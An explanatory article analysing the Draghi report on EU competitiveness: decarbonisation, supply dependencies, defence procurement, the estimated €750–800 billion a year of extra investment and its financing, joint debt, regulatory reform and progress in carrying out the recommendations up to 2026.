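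The report argues that decarbonisation can benefit European industry, but this depends on keeping production in Europe. The EU develops more than a fifth of the world's clean technologies, yet its wind turbine makers' market share fell from 58% in 2017 to 30% in 2022. The argument is weakest for heavy industry. Producers of chemicals, metals, paper and minerals such as cement need about €500 billion over 15 years to decarbonise, and their foreign competitors face looser targets. Draghi wants to give these industries more of the revenue from carbon permits. The EU is also introducing a charge on the carbon content of some imports while it phases out free permits for its own producers. If the charge does not work, he would consider delaying the phase-out.

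Some companies think the targets themselves are the problem. In August 2025 the heads of the European carmakers' and parts suppliers' associations told von der Leyen that the car targets for 2030 and 2035 were no longer feasible. That December the Commission proposed cutting tailpipe emissions by 90% instead of 100% from 2035. Carmakers would compensate for the remaining 10% through low-carbon European steel or cleaner fuels.

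The Centre for European Reform had already criticised calls to extend the deadline, saying an extension would protect carmakers from radical innovation. It asked whether carmakers had put off investing in clean technology because they lacked money or vision. Both sides can cite Draghi, who defends decarbonisation but wants technology-neutral car rules that take account of the market. A later deadline gives carmakers more years of income from combustion engines, but it does not by itself narrow the gap with China, and it penalises firms that invested early.

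The European Commission has adopted Draghi's general approach. Its Clean Industrial Deal of February 2025 combines measures on energy costs with support for heavy industry and clean manufacturing, and the Commission says his findings contributed to it.

### Independence as insurance

The third pillar concerns dependence on other countries. About 40% of Europe's imports come from a few suppliers and are hard to replace, and around half of these come from countries that are not strategic allies. Draghi considers a sudden collapse of trade unlikely, and worries more that a supplier could use the threat of one to divide the EU and influence its decisions.

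The EU also depends on other countries for critical raw materials. China processes 35–70% of the world's nickel, copper, lithium and cobalt, and its export restrictions grew ninefold between 2009 and 2020. Unstable prices make it harder to develop other sources. The price of lithium rose twelvefold in two years and then fell by more than 80%, which kept competitive mines in the EU from opening.

Draghi compares independence to insurance. The premium is the extra cost of not buying from the cheapest supplier, or of holding stocks that Europe may never use. Europe benefits in an emergency, such as the loss of Russian gas. Countries can lower the premium by acting together, because they stop bidding against one another and building the same facilities twice. A shared stockpile can also be smaller than 27 separate ones if shortages strike at different times. But if China stopped exporting to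 the whole EU, every country would need supplies at once, and they would have to agree on who received them first.

To reduce the EU's dependence on other countries, Draghi proposes a "foreign economic policy" that would coordinate trade agreements, investment in resource-rich countries, stockpiles and industrial partnerships. A new EU platform would pool demand for raw materials and negotiate joint purchases. One model is Japan, where a state body invests in mines abroad and manages reserves. Draghi also wants faster permits for European mines, such as lithium mines in Portugal, and more recycling, which could meet over half of the EU's need for clean-technology metals by 2050. A year after his report, *Draghi Report Revisited* (Stoop and Kwak, 2025) found that progress on Europe's dependencies had been uneven and often too slow.

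Semiconductor supplies are harder to secure. Europe relies on Asia for 75–90% of its wafer fabrication, the stage at which manufacturers make chips on silicon discs. The United States is just as dependent. The EU had no contract chipmaker working below 22 nanometres (smaller numbers mean more advanced chips). Draghi thinks the cost may make it unrealistic for Europe to own large, advanced factories. He would support chip design, packaging and selected types of production, and build on Europe's strength in chipmaking equipment, which gives it some leverage over other countries. Companies have announced about €100 billion of investment, mostly with national subsidies. Draghi wants a central EU budget to prevent countries from duplicating each other's work.

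### Defence and space

European countries also duplicate military equipment. They have twelve types of battle tank, while the United States produces one. EU members sent Ukraine ten types of 155 mm howitzer from their stocks, which made supply and repair difficult. Small national orders keep costs high and leave little money for research. The EU spent €10.7 billion on defence research and development in 2022, compared with an American budget of about €130 billion in 2023.

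Draghi recommends joint orders, a preference for European suppliers and mergers between defence companies. The case for mergers is less clear than the case for joint orders. The United States went from 51 main defence contractors in 1990 to five, and its defence department now opposes further mergers because they would harm competition and innovation. Bruegel found in 2026 that the ten largest firms in several European countries already receive most of the orders, often more than 70%. More mergers could make it even harder for start-ups to enter the market.

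Europe has a similar problem in space. Its Galileo satellites provide the world's most accurate positioning, but it has lost its lead in commercial launches and had to launch some of the satellites on SpaceX rockets. The European Space Agency gives companies in each member country contracts worth roughly what that country pays in. Draghi wants to phase out this rule so that contracts go to the best suppliers, though some countries might then contribute less.

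Defence funding is less scarce than it was when Draghi wrote. At that time, only ten EU members spent at least 2% of GDP on defence. Xinhua reports that the European Defence Agency expects EU spending to reach €454 billion in 2026, or 2.4% of GDP. CEPS (2026), a Brussels think tank, estimates that meeting NATO's newer target of 3.5% would bring spending by the alliance's European members to about €700 billion, not far below current American spending.

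Clingendael's *Europe’s Path to Strategic Autonomy in the Defence Industry* (2026) observed that national governments still do most of the defence planning and buying. The EU now offers €150 billion in defence loans through its SAFE programme. Countries must generally use these loans for joint purchases, but they can order alone until the end of May 2026. Di Domenico (2026) therefore overstated the problem in *Europe’s competitiveness gap is turning into a security gap* by saying that SAFE does not oblige countries to buy together. Poland, the largest borrower, is also buying American jets, tanks and missiles, and it rarely coordinates its orders with Germany, according to CEPA's *A Defense Production Plan for Europe*.

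### Did 78% of defence procurement go abroad?

According to Draghi's report, EU countries spent €75 billion on defence procurement between June 2022 and June 2023, with 78% going to suppliers outside the EU, "out of which 63%" went to the United States. It is unclear whether the 63% refers to the total, which would make the American share about €47 billion, or only to foreign purchases, which would make it about €37 billion.

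The International Institute for Strategic Studies later produced a much lower estimate than Draghi's. Faure (2025) reports that it put the share of European procurement spending going to suppliers outside Europe at 48%, with 52% going to European suppliers. Part of the difference may come from definitions, because a British company is European but outside the EU. Timing also matters, because Draghi's figure covers a year of emergency buying, when governments were replacing ammunition and looking for air defences and aircraft. Maulny (2023) lists these needs among the main reasons for buying American.

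The counting method also affects the result. *The costs of relying on non-European defence suppliers*, by the European defence industry's trade association, ASD, gives a foreign share of 75% between February 2022 and mid-2023, but counts only new orders that governments announced publicly. This can give too much weight to a few large foreign deals and miss routine purchases at home.

Bruegel's *Europe's dependence on US foreign military sales* (2025) concluded that the debate over the "almost 80 percent" figure rested on misread data, and that most European governments usually buy from domestic producers. It also found that European reliance on the United States was growing. Proposed sales under the main American arms export programme were equivalent to 28% of European NATO members' equipment spending in 2019–2021 and 51% in 2022–2024. These percentages are not market shares, because a proposal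 can precede delivery by years and some of the work is done in Europe. Poland's proposed purchases exceeded its total procurement.

The 78% figure is therefore a poor guide to Europe's normal buying habits, although Draghi is right that dependence on American weapons is a problem. Spending shares also leave out part of that dependence. Italy assembles F-35 fighter jets for itself and the Netherlands, but the jets still rely on American software updates.

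## The extra €750–800 billion a year and how it would be paid for

Draghi estimates that his strategy needs at least €750–800 billion of additional investment every year, private and public combined. This equals 4.4–4.7% of the EU's 2023 GDP and would raise total investment from about 22% of GDP to about 27%, a rate Europe has not reached since the postwar decades. In 2024 ABC News' *Mario Draghi has solutions for Europe's sluggish economy. Will EU governments listen?* wrongly described the whole sum as public investment.

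### What the number contains

The estimate covers 2025 to 2030 and is based on European Commission figures. Daniel Gros, an economist at Bocconi University, complained in *The EU's latest proposal to save its economy* (Cyprus Mail, 2024) that Draghi supports it with only a few paragraphs and one short table. The energy transition takes €450 billion a year. For defence, the Commission estimated in June 2024 that the EU needed another €500 billion over ten years, or €50 billion a year. That leaves €250–300 billion a year for digital technology and breakthrough innovation.

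"Additional" means above past averages. Bouabdallah, Dorrucci and colleagues (2024), economists at the European Central Bank (ECB), made a similar calculation in *Mind the gap* shortly before Draghi published his report. From the EU's total needs they subtracted average green investment in 2011–2020, average digital investment in 2014–2020 and defence spending in 2022.

The total is only rough because its parts have such different starting points. Some of the increase since those years has already happened, so it is counted both in today's 22% and in the "additional" sum. Defence budgets also pay for wages and fuel, which national accounts do not treat as investment. If Draghi's figures use similar baselines, which seems likely, the real increase would be smaller than the rise from 22% to 27% suggests.

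The ECB economists' total was €5.4 trillion over seven years, or about €770 billion a year. This falls within Draghi's range, but partly by coincidence, because their total includes environmental protection, which his leaves out, and has no separate item for breakthrough innovation. Readers also can't check Draghi's total by adding up the figures for each sector, because those cover other periods. For example, the €100 billion a year for transport that Fortune (2024) quotes is for 2031 to 2050.

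Draghi thinks the total is probably too low. It does not fully cover skills or factories for critical technologies, and adapting to climate change would add to the cost.

### The Marshall Plan comparison

To show the scale, Draghi points out that the Marshall Plan, which helped to rebuild Europe after 1948, amounted to only 1–2% of GDP a year. The Marshall Plan is better compared with the public part of the extra investment, because it was only one source of money for reconstruction, whereas Draghi's figure includes everything that companies, households and governments would have to add. The ECB economists put the public part at about €1.3 trillion over seven years, or roughly 1% of GDP a year, which is about the size of the Marshall Plan. The greater difficulty is that Europe would now have to find the money itself, whereas the Marshall Plan was American aid.

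Gros doubts that Europe needs so much more investment, because it already invests a larger share of GDP than the United States. Draghi looks at "productive" investment, which excludes housing, and finds that private companies in Europe have invested less than American ones since the financial crisis, mostly in computing equipment and intellectual property. Gros agrees that research spending is the main difference. They therefore disagree about the headline total, and Gros has a point that a large total means little until someone says which projects it would pay for.

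### Whether Europe can afford it

Europe has the savings to fund this investment. EU households saved €1,390 billion in 2022, against €840 billion in the United States, and the EU has long lent more to the rest of the world than it borrows. Draghi still had to show that an investment boom would not cause lasting inflation or ruin public finances, so the Commission and the International Monetary Fund (IMF) ran simulations for him.

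In the Commission's simulation, extra investment of about 5% of GDP continues for ten years and then tapers off. GDP is 2% higher by 2030 than it would otherwise have been, and 6% higher after 15 years. Inflation is about 1.2 percentage points higher for the first five years, because spending rises before the new factories and grids are ready.

The IMF finds a gain of 5% after ten years, but it also assumes a 2% rise in total factor productivity (TFP), the part of output that the amount of labour and capital does not explain. The two results therefore support each other less than they seem to.

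Investing 5% of GDP a year for ten years adds up to half a year's output. In return, Europe's annual output would be 6% higher, though some of that would go toward replacing worn-out equipment. The return could be lower still, because more than half of the money is for the energy transition. A wind farm that replaces a working gas plant reduces emissions and fuel imports but adds little to the supply of electricity. Draghi's account of the simulations does not separate this kind of spending from investment in new capacity.

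Private firms have historically made about four-fifths of productive investment in Europe, so Draghi expects them to provide extra investment of around 4% of GDP. In the Commission's model, they would do so without government support only if the cost of capital fell by 2.5 percentage points. A company that now needs a 9% return to justify a new factory, for example, would have to accept 6.5%. The IMF simulation assumes that better capital markets would lower the cost of capital by only 0.2 points. Governments would therefore have to subsidise private investment or cut taxes on it, as well as invest more themselves.

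In the Commission's simulation, the extra investment leaves governments' budget balances, before interest payments, worse than they would otherwise have been until year 20, unless governments save elsewhere. Draghi calls the deterioration temporary, but it would last about two decades, and governments would pay interest on the debt throughout.

Draghi argues that if reforms raised total factor productivity (TFP) by 2% within ten years, the extra tax revenue could cover up to a third of the public cost, provided governments did not spend it on something else. He considers 2% modest because American TFP is over 20% higher than Europe's. Still, Europe has been losing ground for three decades, and even on his assumption, spending cuts, tax increases or borrowing would have to cover at least two-thirds of the public cost.

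### A bigger bill, with more of it public

In July 2025, *Time to be strategic* (Bouabdallah, Dorrucci and colleagues, 2025) raised the estimate to almost €1,200 billion a year for 2025–2031, mainly because of NATO's new target of spending 5% of GDP on defence and related needs by 2035. Since governments pay for nearly all defence, the public share rose from 24% to 43%, or €510 billion a year.

Draghi repeated these figures on 16 September 2025 in his anniversary speech, *One year after the Draghi report*. LaPresse's *EU, Draghi* (2025) quoted him as saying "€510 billion more per year", which means more than past spending, not more than the 2024 estimate. The estimated public part has grown by around €325 billion a year, from about €185 billion in 2024.

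The new total may count some spending twice. NATO's target includes 1.5% of GDP for purposes such as protecting infrastructure and networks, which could overlap with green and digital investment. The ECB economists do not account for spillovers between defence, green and digital investment.

They calculate that existing sources could supply up to €404 billion of the €510 billion:

- about €30 billion from countries with healthy public finances
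- up to €180 billion from flexibility in the EU's fiscal rules
- more than €190 billion from EU funds and loans

This leaves at least €106 billion a year unfunded. Even that estimate is optimistic, because part of the flexibility is a temporary defence exemption that ends in 2028, after which governments must tighten their budgets further. The estimate also depends on private investors paying their usual share, nearly €700 billion a year.

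In his speech, Draghi cited a Commission projection that EU public debt would rise by 10 percentage points over a decade to 93% of GDP, even without the new spending. According to Xinhua, the OECD has warned that higher defence budgets can push up prices and crowd out private activity. Europe would also be competing with many other borrowers. Eurofi's *Relaunching investment in the EU in a context of over-indebtedness* (2026) quotes an official who cited an OECD forecast that governments and companies worldwide would issue $29 trillion of bonds in 2026.

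### Getting savings to companies

Draghi wants to complete the Capital Markets Union, the EU's long-running project to merge national capital markets into one, so that private investors contribute more and governments have to contribute less. Europeans save more than Americans but earn less on their savings. Between 2009 and 2023, household wealth grew by 55% in the euro area and by 151% in the United States. Most European companies borrow from banks, which are poorly suited to financing young firms whose main assets are patents and skilled staff.

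The United States has one markets regulator and one central institution for settling share trades, while Europe has a regulator in every country and more than 20 such institutions. Draghi would turn the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which now coordinates the national regulators, into a single supervisor for the largest companies and trading platforms. National regulators would keep the local ones. He expects "fierce resistance" from national officials and from firms that profit from the divisions. He also wants common insolvency rules, so that investors know what happens if a company in another country fails.

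Pension funds could supply much of the long-term money. They hold assets worth 32% of GDP in the EU and 142% in the United States, and the Netherlands, Denmark and Sweden account for 62% of the EU total. Draghi recommends that other countries copy these three countries' workplace pensions. The new funds would take decades to build up, and they may increase total savings by less than the amount they hold, because some contributions may replace other savings.

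Securitisation could work faster. A bank bundles loans and sells them to investors, which frees it to lend again. In 2022 issuance was 0.3% of GDP in the EU and 4% in the United States. Draghi wants lighter capital requirements for the simpler products, and possibly public guarantees against the first losses. He acknowledges that loosening the rules on finance helped cause the 2007–2008 crisis, and asks for vigilant supervision.

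By September 2026 none of the main changes was in force. *Två år efter Draghirapporten* (Colliander, 2026) reports that the Commission proposed new securitisation rules in June 2025 and a supervision package in December 2025, and that both were still under negotiation. The supervision package would have ESMA directly supervise crypto-asset firms, among others. In March 2026 the Commission also proposed an EU-wide legal form for companies, which falls short of the self-contained set of rules that Draghi wanted for innovative firms.

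### The EU budget

The EU's budget is just over 1% of its GDP, while national budgets together come to nearly 50%. Over 60% of the EU budget goes to farming and poorer regions, and the rest is split among dozens of programmes. Because the EU fixes its budget for seven years at a time, money typically reaches a project nearly five years after the programme was conceived.

Draghi wants the EU budget to have fewer programmes and a "Competitiveness Pillar" for projects that countries would underfund on their own. He also wants more guarantees, under which the budget absorbs part of the loss if an investment fails. The European Investment Bank, the EU's public lender, would take bigger risks on young companies.

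Guarantees and co-financing make public money go further, but their effect is limited. De Sanctis, De Santis and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking private investment and boosting productivity with EU programmes*, found that each euro the EU invests attracts one euro of private finance. At that rate, even the whole EU budget, roughly €170 billion a year, would attract less than a third of the €600 billion or more that Draghi expects from private firms.

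On 16 July 2025 the Commission proposed a budget for 2028–2034 with a new European Competitiveness Fund. Bouabdallah and colleagues estimate that the proposal would close almost 30% of the €106 billion gap if the EU adopted it in full. Member states must approve the budget unanimously, and those that gain from farm and regional spending have good reason to defend that spending. Repayments for the EU's pandemic recovery fund, NextGenerationEU, also begin in 2028 and will cost about €30 billion a year. Draghi suggests postponing them.

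### The argument over joint debt

Draghi's most disputed proposal is that the EU should regularly issue a common safe asset, meaning bonds backed by all members. NextGenerationEU set the precedent in 2020, with €807 billion of borrowing. The new bonds would pay for projects that benefit all countries but that none has enough reason to fund alone, such as cross-border power lines and defence research. They would also help unite capital markets. Banks across Europe could use the same bonds as collateral, and companies' borrowing costs could be set against a single benchmark instead of each government's own rate.

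Draghi supports joint borrowing only if the EU adopts stricter fiscal rules, so that national debts become more sustainable as common debt grows, and if each bond issue has a specific purpose. But he also writes that broader borrowing may be necessary if governments do not carry out the strategy and productivity fails to rise. This weakens the pressure to reform, because governments could expect joint borrowing whether or not they reform.

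That is close to what opponents in the more frugal countries fear. The Centre for European Reform (2024) noted an outcry from some German politicians, although it thought common debt might prove unavoidable. Germany already borrows more cheaply than most of its partners, and the Netherlands is one of eight countries with room to borrow more under EU rules. Both would gain little from lower interest rates and would share responsibility for other countries' debts. Opponents can also point to NextGenerationEU, for which the EU borrowed money without first agreeing on new revenue to repay it. According to Today in the Markets, von der Leyen did not endorse new joint debt when Draghi presented his report, and instead mentioned national contributions or EU-level taxes. An analyst told DW that some parties object on principle and want fewer common projects.

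In his anniversary speech, Draghi conceded that joint borrowing "would not magically expand fiscal space". He argues that it would help EU countries spend the same money better. They gave nearly €190 billion in state aid in 2023, and he cites IMF research that found one country's subsidies often slow growth in neighbouring countries. An EU-backed semiconductor programme spread €8 billion over 14 countries and 68 projects, while Japan put $12 billion into one chipmaker, Rapidus. If common projects raise output by more than the interest on the debt, they eventually pay for themselves.

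This is a good argument for joint projects, but it supports joint debt less directly, because the EU could also pay for the projects from a larger budget. Borrowing is faster and spreads the cost over the life of a power line or a satellite. Draghi now also suggests that a group of willing countries could borrow together. That would get around a German veto, though investors would probably ask for higher interest if Germany didn't take part.

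### Faster decisions and simpler rules

Because the sums depend on reform, Draghi also wants to change how the EU makes decisions. A new law takes 19 months on average from proposal to signature. He would replace several overlapping procedures with one "Competitiveness Coordination Framework", in which national leaders set a few priorities, each with its own plan and funding.

Draghi would also let governments decide more matters by qualified majority (55% of countries with 65% of the population) instead of unanimity. The treaties contain a shortcut for this, but all governments must agree to use it, including those that value their veto. If some refuse, Draghi wants smaller groups of countries to go ahead under the EU's existing rules for "enhanced cooperation".

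On regulation, Draghi proposes a Commission vice-president for simplification, a review of existing law at the start of each term, and a 25% cut in reporting duties, or up to 50% for small firms. In support, he notes that the EU passed about 13,000 acts between 2019 and 2024, while the United States enacted about 3,500 laws and 2,000 resolutions at federal level. He warns that the two systems are hard to compare, and the breakdown in Part B of the report shows why. Only 515 of the EU's acts were ordinary legislation, and 5,713 were measures implementing existing laws. The American figure covers what Congress passed, not the rules that federal agencies write. Costs to companies are better evidence. For example, complying with the EU's sustainability reporting rules costs from €150,000 for unlisted companies to €1 million for listed ones.

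### How much the EU has carried out

In January 2025 the Commission published the Competitiveness Compass, a plan for its five-year term that builds on Draghi's analysis, according to the European Commission's *The Draghi report*. Several organisations have since tried to measure progress, and Colliander compares their results:

| Who counted | What they counted | Result in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| European Policy Innovation Council (EPIC), a Brussels think tank | 383 recommendations, checked against adopted laws | 15.7% fully carried out, 41.3% fully or partly |
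| Institut Montaigne, a French think tank | 567 smaller recommendations | 30% carried out |
| *Le Figaro*, a French newspaper | Draghi's basic measures | 26% carried out |
| European Commission | Main initiatives in the Compass | 90% directly inspired by Draghi's most urgent recommendations |

The Commission's figure measures where its plans came from, not whether they became law. The other figures differ partly because they divide the report differently. ANSA's *Draghi report* (2024) counted only about 170 proposals. When a proposal is split into smaller steps, the easy ones can count as finished before the difficult ones are done, which may help explain Institut Montaigne's higher figure. The institute also judges progress by Draghi's own timetable and finds Europe broadly on schedule, mainly because of measures the Commission can take by itself.

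EPIC's count is the most useful for tracking change over time. In its first audit, in September 2025, EPIC found 43 recommendations fully carried out, 77 partly carried out, 176 in progress and 87 untouched, according to doc.surf's *Draghi report*. The fully completed share rose from 11.2% to 15.1% by January 2026, but only to 15.7% by July, a gain of about two recommendations in six months.

Progress has been greater where political pressure is stronger. In defence, the share of recommendations fully or partly carried out rose from 14.3% to 78.6%. In energy, the share is 21.7%, and the EU has fully carried out only one of the 83 recommendations. Colliander also gives a figure of 6.4% for digitalisation and technology, the field Draghi considers most important for growth, but does not specify whether it includes recommendations that were partly carried out.

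All these counts give a minor change in reporting rules the same weight as the creation of a single European markets regulator. The argument that the EU can afford the extra investment depends on the few large reforms that would attract private money or raise productivity, and most of those are still proposals. The Commission's department for financial markets has fully carried out 17.9% of its 28 recommendations, slightly above the average, even though the main capital market laws are unfinished.

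Draghi has become more impatient. In his 2025 speech he said Europe was "in a harder place" than a year earlier and had no clear way to finance the investment it needed. He called its excuses for moving slowly complacency, and asked for firm dates and for results within months. In August 2026 he and Patrick Collison, a founder of the payments company Stripe, launched the Rhine Group to press for reform from outside the EU institutions. Its chief executive, the economist Luis Garicano, said at the launch that the reform agenda had stalled.
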